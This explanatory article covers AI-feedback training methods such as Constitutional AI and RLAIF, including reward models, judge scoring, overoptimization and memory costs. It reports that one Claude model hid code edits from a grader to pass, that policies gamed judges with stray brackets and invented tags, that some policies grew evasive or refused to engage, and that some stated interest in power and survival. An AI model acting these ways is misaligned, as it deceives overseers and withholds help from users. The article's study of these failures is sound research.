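When p is 1, the second term disappears and the formula is the same as for a human choice. That loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, so training on a hard label always moves the scores further apart. When p is 0.75, the loss is lowest where σ(Δ) is also 0.75, at a gap of about 1.1. If the scores are already 3 points apart, training on this label moves them closer together.

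| Labeler's probability for A | Score gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 1.00 | No limit |

Bai and colleagues found that soft labels led to much better results than hard ones. They suspect this is because the labeler's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that about three in four of the answers it gives 75% are right. Clear cases then move the scores much more than close calls do. The InstructGPT contractors' comparisons didn't indicate how clear each case was, though disagreement between contractors supplied some of that information across the whole dataset.

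### Why the researchers clamped chain-of-thought labels

In a second version of the method, the labeler wrote out its reasoning before it chose, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The researchers used the helpful RLHF model as the labeler in this version because it typically wrote better reasoning than a pretrained model.

The reasoning usually ended by naming the better response, so the answer was already in the text when the software read the probabilities of (A) and (B). Those probabilities were therefore near 0 or 1 even when the choice was a close call. A label of 0.99 trains the reward model to score the two responses 4.6 points apart, which is far too much for a pair that the labeler might have decided the other way on a second attempt at reasoning.

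Averaging over several written arguments would restore some of the uncertainty. Bai and colleagues averaged five samples for each of their 438 test comparisons, and accuracy rose slightly. For the training labels, they instead clamped the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which took less compute. Limits of 20% and 80% had improved results slightly, and the tighter limits improved them further.

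Without clamping, the policies learned to give more extreme responses, probably because RL rewards differences in score. If the reward model has learned gaps of 4 or 5 points, a policy gains much more reward by exaggerating whatever the labeler preferred than it would if the same preferences produced gaps of 0.4 points. The drawback is that clamped labels carry little information about confidence, since nearly all of them are either 0.4 or 0.6.

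### One reward model for two kinds of labels

Bai and colleagues trained the reward model on the 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. AI labels made up about 57% of the data, and they call the result a hybrid. They note that they could have mixed human and AI labels for both qualities, but left out human harmlessness labels to show that the method works without them.

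The reward model gives a single score for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so it has to learn from the prompt which standard applies. A refusal may score lower than a full answer when the request is ordinary and higher when it is dangerous. The balance between helpfulness and harmlessness depends on the mix of comparisons used to train the reward model, and the RL run has no separate setting for it.

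After training, the reward model's weights encode how the labeler applied the 16 principles, so the reward model can score a response without seeing any of them. Rewriting a principle then has no effect until the labeler labels the pairs again and a new reward model is trained on those labels.

### The RL stage, and what the paper leaves out

SL-CAI then became the policy. Its training prompts included all those from the earlier stages and another 965,442 that a model had written, about 1.28 million in total. The labeler had compared responses to only 182,831 of them, so the reward model had to generalize to most of the prompts in RL.

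Bai and colleagues call the pipeline from the labels onward "exactly the same as RLHF", but they don't mention a critic or a reference model when they describe the RL stage. They say only that all runs used the same hyperparameters (training settings) as the April work.

Those settings make it fairly safe to infer that the reference model was a frozen copy of SL-CAI. In April, Bai and colleagues used PPO with a KL penalty measured against the initial policy, and in Constitutional AI the initial policy is SL-CAI. With the April coefficient, the penalty would again have had very little effect on the reward.

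Constitutional AI very probably trained a critic, since PPO ordinarily does, but the paper doesn't report the critic's size or starting weights. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a later comparison of training methods, started its critic from the reward model, as InstructGPT did. Most of the 2024 runs used a KL coefficient of 0.05, fifty times Anthropic's.

### What the crowdworkers preferred

To compare the finished models, the researchers had crowdworkers converse with two models at a time and choose the better answer to each message. They converted these choices into Elo scores, a type of rating used in chess, where only the differences between scores have meaning. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. The main results are for models with 52 billion weights and are based on 10,274 comparisons of helpfulness and 8,135 of harmlessness, across 24 versions of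 the models.

The policies trained with AI labels, called RL-CAI, were significantly more harmless than SL-CAI and both kinds of RLHF model. They were less harmful than the RLHF models at the same level of helpfulness. Chain-of-thought labels made the policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than labels without reasoning did.

This is good evidence for the pipeline as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of replacing human labels with AI labels, because the RLHF runs started from a pretrained model, while the RL-CAI runs started from SL-CAI and benefited from its revised answers.

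The instructions to crowdworkers had also changed. For the December tests, Bai and colleagues told them to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were harmless. The human harmlessness labels were collected earlier, when crowdworkers had no such instruction and often favored evasive answers. The RLHF model had therefore learned to give evasive answers, which the new tests penalized. Its harmlessness score fell late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive.

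A separate measure is less favorable to the RL-CAI models. The researchers trained a language model to predict how harmful a conversation was on a scale from 0 to 4, using ratings by people who had tried to provoke harmful answers. By this score, the model trained on both kinds of human labels became steadily less harmful during RL, as did the RL-CAI models. At least part of the gap in Elo scores therefore comes from how the models avoided harm, since the model trained on human labels often did so by refusing to engage.

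### Over-training

RL-CAI policies could also be over-trained. Over-trained models were sometimes too harsh toward people who sent harmful prompts, and they added stock reassurances to their replies. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model correctly answered that they aren't and that the idea is harmful, but then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are".

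The principles reward condemning racism and being kind to the user. Training had pushed the policy to do more of each because that raised its score, whether or not the conversation called for it. The April reward model, which was trained on human labels, had a related weakness. When Bai and colleagues trained a policy against it, the policy's harmlessness scores rose to the extreme upper end of the range in the reward model's training data, while its helpfulness scores stayed within the normal range. Switching from human to AI labels doesn't fix this problem, because in both cases the policy trains against a frozen reward model with errors.

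Because an AI labeled the comparisons, Bai and colleagues could discourage overreactive or accusatory answers by rewriting some of the comparison principles, without new work from crowdworkers. They describe the improvement as qualitative and give no measurements. They also found that drawing a different principle for each comparison gave more robust scores than using one throughout.

### A general principle, and a reward model without human labels

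The 2022 principles mostly target familiar harms such as toxicity, bias and illegal advice. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues examined subtler behavior, such as an assistant stating that it wants power or would deceive people to survive. They tried two kinds of constitution. The first had four principles for each of five such traits, and the second had nine versions of one general idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity".

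Kundu and colleagues used larger models than those of 2022 and divided the work differently. The labeler was a pretrained model with 175 billion weights, the same size as the largest reward model. The model that wrote the response pairs had only 6.4 billion weights and 250 steps of helpfulness training. When they compared it with models of 22 and 175 billion weights in the same role, the smallest consistently led to the best reward model for these traits. They suggest that it wrote more varied responses, which would give the labeler clearer differences to judge.

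This complicates the earlier advice to take pairs from the model RL starts from, but doesn't refute it. The size comparison measured how well reward models did on a fixed set of questions, while the advice is about how well they guide a policy.

Reward models trained on the same data performed much better on the traits at 175 billion weights than at 52 billion, and the general principle seemed to work only at the larger size. At that size, the reward model trained on the general principle also judged ordinary harms more accurately than one trained on human labels of helpfulness and harmlessness, in a test of 500 comparisons where four crowdworkers had agreed on the more harmless response.

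For RL, the researchers trained three policies that differed only in their reward models. All three started from the same partly trained helpful model, without an SL-CAI stage, and used the same prompts.

| Reward model's principles | AI comparisons | Human helpfulness comparisons | Result of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 97,706 | None | Best at about 250 steps, then increasingly evasive and less helpful |
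| General | 97,706 | 97,706 | As helpful as the policy with the 2022 principles and nearly as harmless |
| The 16 of 2022 | 97,706 | 97,706 | Helpful and harmless, but stated more interest in power and survival |

Kundu and colleagues call the first run "truly RLAIF" because no human comparison went into its reward model. But its policy had already learned from human helpfulness labels, which may be why it remained reasonably useful for the first 250 steps. Later, when asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, it recommended that the user consult human experts and offered to help with simpler tasks. The second run's policy answered the question and said it wouldn't deceive or harm anyone to survive.

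How bad this evasiveness looks depends on the measure. The first policy was the most harmless of the three by the automatic harmfulness score, since an answer with no content can't do much harm. Crowdworkers, who were told to penalize evasion, rated it lower late in training. Human helpfulness labels prevented the evasiveness in the second run. No run used AI labels for helpfulness, so these results don't show whether those labels had to come from people.

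The general principle also leaves more of the decision to the labeler, which has to supply its own idea of what is good for humanity. Kundu and colleagues list this as a drawback of their approach. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares constitutions for AI with legal interpretation, adds that the labeler's idea comes from its training data and may favor the perspectives most common there, in ways that are hard to notice before release. Specific principles give developers finer control over particular harms, but someone has to choose them. *C3AI* (2025) used a statistical procedure instead of hand-picking to reduce 58 of Anthropic's principles to 15 for training one of its models.

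### What Anthropic discloses about current training

Anthropic's constitution was once a list of one-sentence instructions. The January 2026 version runs to more than 35,000 tokens, according to Willison (2026) in *Claude's new constitution*. The preface to *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), describes the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its Claude models and states that the document plays a "crucial role" in training them.

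Anthropic says in its announcement *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude uses the constitution to make several kinds of synthetic training data, including example conversations, responses that fit the constitution's values, and "rankings of possible responses", all of which can help train later models. The labeler also ranked responses against written principles in 2022, and writing responses that fit the constitution resembles the helpful RLHF model's job in the revision stage.

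The statement doesn't explain how Anthropic uses the rankings in training. Anthropic could use them to train a reward model, as in 2022, or to train the policy more directly. It also writes that its approach has "evolved significantly" since 2023, when it first trained Claude models with Constitutional AI. The 2022 pipeline is therefore a poor guide to how many models the training uses today.

System cards, the reports that accompany new models, add little about the method. The training section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, has one sentence on post-training, the stage that includes RL. That sentence says the aim is an assistant whose behavior fits the constitution, but names no labeler, reward model, critic or RL algorithm. The section also mentions synthetic data from other models and says crowd workers help improve Anthropic's models through "preference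 selection", among other tasks, so people apparently still compare responses. Anthropic has not published how much of the preference data comes from them.

Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the types of text used in training, but the entry doesn't distinguish human preferences from AI ones.

For the models of September and October 2026, Anthropic (2026) repeats the single sentence on post-training almost word for word. Its summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5 adds, in a passage about honesty, that in some exercises Claude hid code edits from an automated system that graded its programming work, in order to get a passing result. Some of its training therefore included an automatic grader that the policy had an incentive to manipulate. The summary doesn't specify whether the grader was a language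 model or a set of software tests.

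## 2023 and 2024: AI labels tested against human labels, and direct scoring

The Constitutional AI experiments couldn't isolate the effect of AI labels, because the policies trained on those labels also started from a different model. Lee and colleagues at Google ran a more controlled comparison, releasing the results in September 2023 and publishing them at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. For each task, their RLHF and RLAIF policies started from the same model and used the same RL algorithm, and the main difference was whether people or a language model had labeled the comparisons. In a second experiment, the researchers removed the reward model and had a language model score the policy's responses during RL.

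### The models in the comparison

All the models came from PaLM 2, a Google model family whose sizes the paper gives only as letters. The labeler was PaLM 2 L, the largest size in the study. The policy, reward model and critic were all versions of PaLM 2 XS, the smallest. The labeler was instruction-tuned but had not been trained with RL, so its judgments didn't come from an earlier RLHF run.

The policy and the critic both started from the SFT model, which was also the reference for the KL penalty. In InstructGPT, the critic started from the reward model instead.

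Lee and colleagues compared RLAIF with RLHF on summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. People had already compared 92,000 pairs of summaries for OpenAI and more than 40,000 pairs of replies for each of Anthropic's two dialogue datasets. The researchers trained the RLHF reward models on those human labels. For RLAIF, they had PaLM 2 L label the same pairs, so both sets of reward models were trained on the same text.

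For RL they used a modified version of REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO. Its loss for one response is:

loss = −Σ log π(y_t) × (r(x, y) − value_t)

The sum runs over the response's tokens. Every token's return is the reward model's score for the whole response, and the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss. If the score is 1.0 and the critic's values for three tokens are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, their advantages are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The loss has no ratio to an old policy and no clip. REINFORCE can run without a critic, but Lee and colleagues trained one to reduce noise, so their RL stage had the same four roles as InstructGPT's.

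### Labeling each pair in both orders

The labeler received the instructions and two responses, and its probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2" served as a soft label. *Constitutional AI* used nearly the same procedure, but Lee and colleagues also measured how much the order of the responses mattered. They collected each preference twice, swapping the responses the second time. If a labeler's preference depends only on content, its answer should switch between "1" and "2" after the swap.

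When the order of the two summaries in a pair was swapped, the models often preferred the same position again, so their choice depended on position rather than content. This happened in 18% of pairs for PaLM 2 L, 21% for the middle-sized PaLM 2 S, and 56% for PaLM 2 XS, the smallest. The direction of the bias also varied. When L preferred the same position both times, it was the first position in 94% of cases, while for XS it was the second in 99%.

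The remedy was to average the two results. If the labeler gives response A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the final label is 0.7. If the labeler instead gives 0.95 to whichever response comes first, A gets 0.95 and then 0.05, and the label is 0.5. A reward model trained on that label will learn to score the two responses alike. Averaging therefore keeps the reward model from learning a false preference from position bias, but it can't recover the preference an unbiased labeler would have had. It also doubles the number of labeler runs.

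Larger labelers agreed with people more often. On summaries, L matched the human choice in 78.0% of pairs, S in 73.8% and XS in 62.7%. Lee and colleagues compare L's 78.0% with the 73% to 77% agreement among people that Stiennon and colleagues had estimated for the same dataset. The comparison probably favors the labeler, because the Google test used only pairs on which the human annotator had been confident.

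Having the model write out its reasoning before the verdict usually raised agreement slightly. With the detailed instructions for summaries, however, adding eight solved examples lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. Averaging the verdicts from 16 randomly sampled chains of reasoning also lowered it, from 78.0% to as low as 72.8%. Bai and colleagues had seen a small gain from averaging five. Lee and colleagues suggest that random sampling produces worse reasoning than always taking the most probable token.

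### Equal on two tasks, ahead on one

People then ranked the finished policies' responses without knowing which policy had written them. For the harmless task, they instead marked each response as harmful or harmless. Three raters judged each of about 2,000 examples.

| Task and measure | As rated | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% | 61% |
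| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLHF preferred to SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless responses: RLAIF | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless responses: RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless responses: SFT | 64% | 64% |

The correction for length matters most for summaries. Raters tend to like longer ones, and summaries from the RLAIF and RLHF policies averaged 164 and 161 characters, against 132 for the SFT model. To estimate the effect of length, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used its prediction for summaries of equal length. This removed more than half of each policy's lead over a 50% win rate. They call the method imperfect because it relies on the regression having learned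 how length affects preference.

RLAIF and RLHF lost about the same amount, so the correction doesn't change how they compare. On summaries and helpful dialogue, the raters showed no statistically significant preference for either, though small differences could still exist.

RLAIF's lead over RLHF on harmlessness was significant. But the raters judged only whether a response was harmful, so an evasive answer counted as a success. The 88% harmless rate therefore doesn't show that the policy was a better assistant overall.

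AI feedback also had a small part in the RLHF results. To choose the final version of each RLHF and RLAIF policy, Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints with high reward, had a language model compare their responses with the SFT model's, and read a dozen examples themselves.

The researchers read the summaries and noticed that those from RLHF sometimes added plausible details that weren't in the post, such as the writer's age, and that those from RLAIF sometimes contained run-on sentences. A blind rating of 70 examples found no significant difference between the two. Summaries from both policies often ended in stray periods or spaces, possibly a mild form of reward hacking, and the researchers deleted these characters before the human evaluation.

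### Less accurate reward models, equal policies

The reward models were less evenly matched than the policies. Lee and colleagues tested them on human comparisons that neither had seen in training.

| Task | Reward model with AI labels | Reward model with human labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% | 5.1 points |
| Helpful dialogue | 67.8% | 76.0% | 8.2 points |
| Harmless dialogue | 69.7% | 72.1% | 2.4 points |

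The test favors the human-label models because the same annotators produced both their training labels and the held-out labels. Some of the 5-point gap on summaries may reflect those annotators' habits rather than quality. The test also counts every pair equally, whereas RL depends on how the reward model ranks the responses that the policy writes.

A second experiment shows more clearly that this accuracy can mislead. The researchers trained two summarization policies on AI labels from different prompts, one short and one with detailed instructions and written reasoning. The short prompt's reward model was more accurate on held-out human comparisons (77.9% against 74.2%), but raters preferred the detailed prompt's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length. The AI labels themselves agreed with human choices more often for the detailed prompt (78.0%) than for the short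 one (76.1%), so label agreement correctly predicted which policy raters would prefer.

Lee and colleagues still consider accuracy correlated with usefulness, and both of their comparisons involve only two reward models, but the results do rule out choosing a reward model by held-out accuracy alone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a general reason. Even if a reward model's errors are small on average, RL favors responses with high scores, including those scored too high by mistake. The policy may therefore concentrate on responses where the errors are largest.

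Policies trained on AI labels and on human labels performed equally well on these tasks, but that also doesn't show that AI labels are as good as human ones on other tasks. All the policies were small, and the labeler was a much larger model that probably wrote better summaries than any of them. Developers who are training their strongest model don't have a better one to use as the labeler.

Lee and colleagues took a first step toward that case by labeling summaries with PaLM 2 XS, a model the same size as the policy. Its labels were much worse, and the reward model trained on them reached only 66.4% accuracy. Raters still preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the large labeler was used, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. After correction for length, both figures were 59%.

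### Direct RLAIF: the judge's score as the reward

In the experiments described so far, the labeler's preferences reached the policy through a reward model. Direct RLAIF (d-RLAIF) removes the reward model. During RL, a frozen language model acts as a judge instead of a labeler. It rates each response, and the rating is used as the reward.

For summaries, the prompt tells the judge to rate quality from 1, "awful", to 10, a perfect summary. It then presents the post and the policy's summary, and ends with the word "SCORE:". The software doesn't have the judge write a number. It takes the probability of each score from 1 to 10, scales these so that they sum to 1, and computes the average:

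s(x, y) = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

Suppose the judge assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the scores 7, 8 and 9. The weighted average is 3.5 + 2.4 + 1.8 = 7.7. Lee and colleagues then rescale the score to lie between −1 and 1. The simplest way to do this is to subtract the midpoint, 5.5, and divide by 4.5, which gives a reward of about 0.49.

The average can change with small improvements when the most likely score does not. If a slightly better summary shifts the probabilities to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the most likely score is still 7, but the average rises to 7.9 and the reward to 0.53, so the policy can learn from the difference.

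The judge scores one response at a time, so response order cannot bias it. But it has to apply the same scale to thousands of responses, whereas a labeler only has to pick the better of two.

| Role | Canonical RLAIF | Direct RLAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler, before RL | PaLM 2 L or XS | None |
| Source of the reward during RL | Reward model, XS, frozen | Judge, XS, frozen |
| Policy | XS, trained | XS, trained |
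| Reference model | XS, frozen | XS, frozen |
| Critic | XS, trained | XS, trained |

Direct RLAIF skips the labeling stage and reward model training, but its RL stage uses as many models as before. The judge replaces the reward model, and the critic remains because the judge, like the reward model, gives only one number per response. In this experiment, the judge was no larger than the reward model and didn't need to write out its reasoning, so scoring a response took a single forward pass, although over a longer prompt.

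Lee and colleagues chose the small model as the judge to save computation, even though it had been their least accurate labeler. A judge has to score every new response in every round, so a larger one would need more computation. In canonical RLAIF, the labeler runs only once over a fixed dataset, so they point out that using a very large model may still be feasible.

Raters preferred the direct policy's summaries to the SFT model's 74% of the time (65% after correcting for length). They preferred those of the canonical policy whose labeler was also PaLM 2 XS to the SFT model's 68% of the time (59% corrected). Between these two policies, they preferred the direct one 60% of the time (56% corrected). The policy that used the large labeler beat the SFT model 71% of the time (59% corrected), but the paper has no head-to-head comparison between it and the direct policy.

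On helpful dialogue, the direct policy beat the SFT model 66% of the time. In this experiment, the judge, the initial policy, and the reference model were all the same checkpoint, so the policy improved using judgments from the model it started as. Since the judge and the reference model don't change during RL, one frozen copy could in principle serve as both, and the four roles would need only three sets of weights. The paper doesn't report whether the researchers did this.

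### Why a reward model goes stale

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for direct RLAIF's advantage: a reward model only approximates the labeler's preferences, and it becomes stale as the policy changes. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, and it also changed the form of the feedback, from choosing between two responses to rating one.

A reward model usually becomes stale during RL, as the policy's responses become less like the ones the reward model learned from. In the Google experiments, the mismatch existed from the start because the response pairs in the OpenAI and Anthropic datasets came from those companies' models, not PaLM 2.

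*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimized too heavily against a reward model. Human judgments of every checkpoint would have been too expensive, so the researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-weight reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labeled the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then used PPO to train 1.2-billion-weight policies on the smaller models' scores, and scored the policies' responses with the gold model.

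The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Lambert describes the same pattern in practical RLHF runs, where the training reward keeps climbing and other evaluations peak and decline. Gao and colleagues found that a short formula fitted the gold score well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, and let a and b be constants fitted to the data:

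gold gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The gain peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero when d is e times as large, at about 7.4 times the divergence. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, for example, the gain peaks at 0.74, where d is about 7.4 and the divergence is about 55. By a divergence of about 400, the policy is no better than when it started, although the reward model scores it higher than ever.

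In the RL runs, a was about the same for every reward model, but b was smaller for the larger ones. In the example, lowering b from 0.1 to 0.075 doubles the peak gain to 1.5 and moves the peak to a divergence of about 400. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance.

Gao and colleagues link the two constants to two kinds of error. The first is random noise in the scores. A policy that selects for high scores partly selects answers that scored well by chance, so the true reward grows more slowly than the predicted one, but under their assumptions it never falls. The decline must have another cause, which they expect to be mainly the shift away from the training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and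 RL will produce answers far longer than any in that data.

In these runs, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It made training settle closer to the starting point, but the gold score at any given distance from that point was the same with or without it. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Retraining the reward model on fresh responses should help more. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an additional gain of b × d × log k. In the example with b = 0.1, a policy at a divergence of 400 gains nothing with one reward model but would gain about 1.4 with two. This assumes that a and b stay the same after each retraining and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test the prediction by retraining reward models. Lee and colleagues also mention retraining as a remedy for staleness,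 but consider it time-consuming.

The amount of labeled data also limits how far a policy can safely move. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a limit on the achievable gain in a simplified model where response qualities are random draws from a bell curve. The limit grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. They had a 70-billion-weight reward model label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights on the labels. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

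If the number of comparisons is the limiting factor, using cheap AI labels to go from 92,000 comparisons to 920,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 10%, because log M rises only from 11.4 to 13.7. The test used methods that select or reweight the initial model's responses, not PPO. Gao and colleagues found that RL uses much more divergence for the same improvement, so the safe values of K don't carry over directly to an RL run.

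### A fixed judge can still be exploited

In the gold-model experiments, one model labels pairs and another learns from the labels, as in canonical RLAIF. Direct RLAIF would correspond to using the gold model itself as the reward. That would remove the gap between the reward model and its labeler, and therefore the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

But they also describe a second gap, between the labels and what people want. Their experiments leave it out because they define the gold model as correct. Using a judge doesn't close that gap. A judge has no comparison dataset to become outdated, but it was also trained on a limited range of text, and RL can lead the policy to produce responses that the judge scores incorrectly.

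*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes a test in which a frozen 1.5-billion-weight model judged a policy's responses to grade-school math problems. The judge was given the problem, the correct answer and the policy's response, and scored correctness from 1 to 5. Without a penalty on the policy, the judge's score rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early. The policy had learned to raise its score with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. A penalty on the size of the gradient prevented the worst of this. So did a KL penalty, which means the reference model was still useful in a run with no trained reward model.

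The judge in that test was small, and a stronger one should be harder to fool. But a response doesn't need strange formatting to fool a judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the responses that exploited math judges were ordinary wrong solutions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) treats reward hacking as the limit on long RL runs, whether the reward comes from a trained reward model or a language-model judge.

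The Google results don't contradict this evidence, because Lee and colleagues had people rate only the checkpoints they had selected. The 74% win rate therefore can't show whether longer training would have made the summaries worse. A judge that shares its weights with the initial policy may also miss the errors that the policy tends to make. Direct RLAIF solves the problem of a reward model becoming outdated as the policy changes, but a team still needs an independent check on the judge's scores.

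### Cheap labels, and what people still label in 2026

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. For the AI label, they used OpenAI's prices for GPT-4 at the time and assumed 830 tokens of input and 61 tokens of written reasoning, counted twice because the model labeled each pair in both orders. For the human label, they assumed 304 words of reading at about $0.11 per 50 words. At these rates, labeling all 92,000 pairs of summaries would cost about $5,500 with the model and $62,000 with people. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI labeler.

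The price gap has since widened. In *Lecture 7*, a set of course slides from 2026, Lambert puts the price of human preference data at $1 to $10 or more per prompt and that of AI feedback at less than $0.01. He writes that AI feedback eventually became the default, and that its low price opened RLHF experiments to people who previously could not afford them.

He considers synthetic data the clear winner for the example responses used in supervised fine-tuning, but calls the picture mixed for preference data. Academic studies find that AI labels perform about as well as human ones, while leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. He adds that some of this advantage may come from the companies' prompts or from signals in how people use their products. Academic researchers can't easily check this because they have little access to high-quality human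 data.

Lambert also reports a rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. The difference matters because averaging labels reduces noise but not bias. If three annotators are each right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 84% of the time. A labeler that favors confident-sounding answers will favor them however often it is asked, and a reward model trained on its labels will learn this preference as if it were part of quality. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), on reward models for images and text, still attributes poor labels in several AI-labeled datasets to position and style bias.

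Much recent work therefore combines the two sources. Lee and colleagues saw no benefit from simply pooling them. Their summarization policy trained on both kinds of labels beat the SFT model 71% of the time, against 74% for one trained on human labels alone, and the difference was not significant. According to Lambert, later studies on a broader range of tasks got the best results by sending difficult comparisons to people and most of the rest to a model. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) considers the case of many AI labels and fewer human ones, and defines bias as any difference between the AI's probability of preferring a response and people's. Liu, Shi and Sun report that RLAIF can match RLHF on summaries and dialogue, but that many systems keep some human supervision to maintain quality.

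All these comparisons treat human choices as the standard, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) disputes. It argues that annotators' answers often don't express any real preference, and that researchers should establish what the labels measure before refining the methods that learn from them. If so, an AI labeler's 78% agreement with people is hard to interpret, since some of the human choices it missed may have been arbitrary. Agreement among raters doesn't fully answer the objection. The raters in the Google study ranked responses fairly consistently, scoring between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement partly reflected a shared liking for longer summaries.

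## What the models cost in memory, and where they run

Companies with large computing clusters did most of the work described so far. In 2023, open-source developers tried to reproduce InstructGPT's pipeline on much smaller machines, and the number of large models in the RL stage became an obstacle. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) describe a free software library for RLHF in *trlX*. They write that PPO needs a prohibitive amount of memory because the policy, the reference model and a reward model of similar size must all stay in memory throughout training.

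In *DeepSpeed-Chat*, Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft attribute the computing demands of the RL stage mainly to storing several models and generating the responses. One example pairs a policy of 13 billion weights with a reward model of only 350 million. On one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs), supervised fine-tuning took 2.5 hours, reward-model training 15 minutes and RL 10.8 hours.

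### Bytes per weight

A model's memory use depends on how many bytes the system stores for each weight. A frozen model needs only the weight itself, usually in a 16-bit (2-byte) format. A model in training needs five numbers per weight.

| Stored for each weight | Trained model | Frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| The weight, in 16 bits | 2 bytes | 2 bytes |
| Its gradient, in 32 bits | 4 bytes | None |
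| A master copy of the weight, in 32 bits | 4 bytes | None |
| Adam's running average of the gradient | 4 bytes | None |
| Adam's running average of the squared gradient | 4 bytes | None |
| Total | 18 bytes | 2 bytes |

The items for the trained model come from an overview of parallel training by Narayanan. NVIDIA's software documentation page *Distributed Optimizer* gives the same total. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on spreading training over many GPUs, gives 16 bytes because its gradients take 2 bytes instead of 4.

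The 32-bit master copy is needed because 16-bit numbers are too coarse for small updates. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 has no effect. The 32-bit copy keeps the 0.001, and after several such updates the 16-bit weight changes too.

### Four models, very different totals

Multiplying these figures by model size gives the minimum memory for an RL run. The table compares a run in which all four models have 7 billion weights with the largest InstructGPT run, which had a 175-billion-weight policy and a 6-billion-weight reward model. The InstructGPT column is an estimate from the published sizes. One GB is a billion bytes.

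| Model | All four at 7 billion | Largest InstructGPT run |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, trained | 126 GB | 3,150 GB |
| Critic, trained | 126 GB | 108 GB |
| Reference model, frozen | 14 GB | 350 GB |
| Reward model, frozen | 14 GB | 12 GB |
| Total | 280 GB | 3,620 GB |

Even the 7-billion-weight run needs at least four GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, before it has processed any text.

The number of models is therefore a poor guide to memory use. A frozen model with 63 billion weights takes up as much memory as a 7-billion-weight model in training. When all four models are the same size, removing the critic saves nine times as much memory as removing the reference model, which helps explain why later methods sought to remove the critic.

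There is a shortcut for the usual setup. The policy and reference model are the same size, and so are the critic and reward model. Each pair has one trained and one frozen member, so it costs 20 bytes per weight:

total bytes = 20 × (weights in the policy + weights in the reward model)

For the smallest InstructGPT run, with a 1.3-billion-weight policy, this gives 20 × 7.3 billion bytes, or 146 GB. The critic and reward model account for 120 GB of that. In the DeepSpeed-Chat example, the small reward model and a critic of the same size would need only 7 GB of the 267 GB total.

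### When the labeler adds to the total

Suppose a team adds a labeler with 70 billion weights to the 7-billion-weight run. The labeler is frozen, so it needs 140 GB, or two bytes per weight. The form of RLAIF determines whether the RL stage needs that memory.

| Method | Memory for labeling | Memory for the RL stage |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | None (people label) | 280 GB |
| Canonical RLAIF, 70-billion labeler | 140 GB | 280 GB |
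| Direct RLAIF, 7-billion judge | None | 280 GB |
| Direct RLAIF, 70-billion judge | None | 406 GB |

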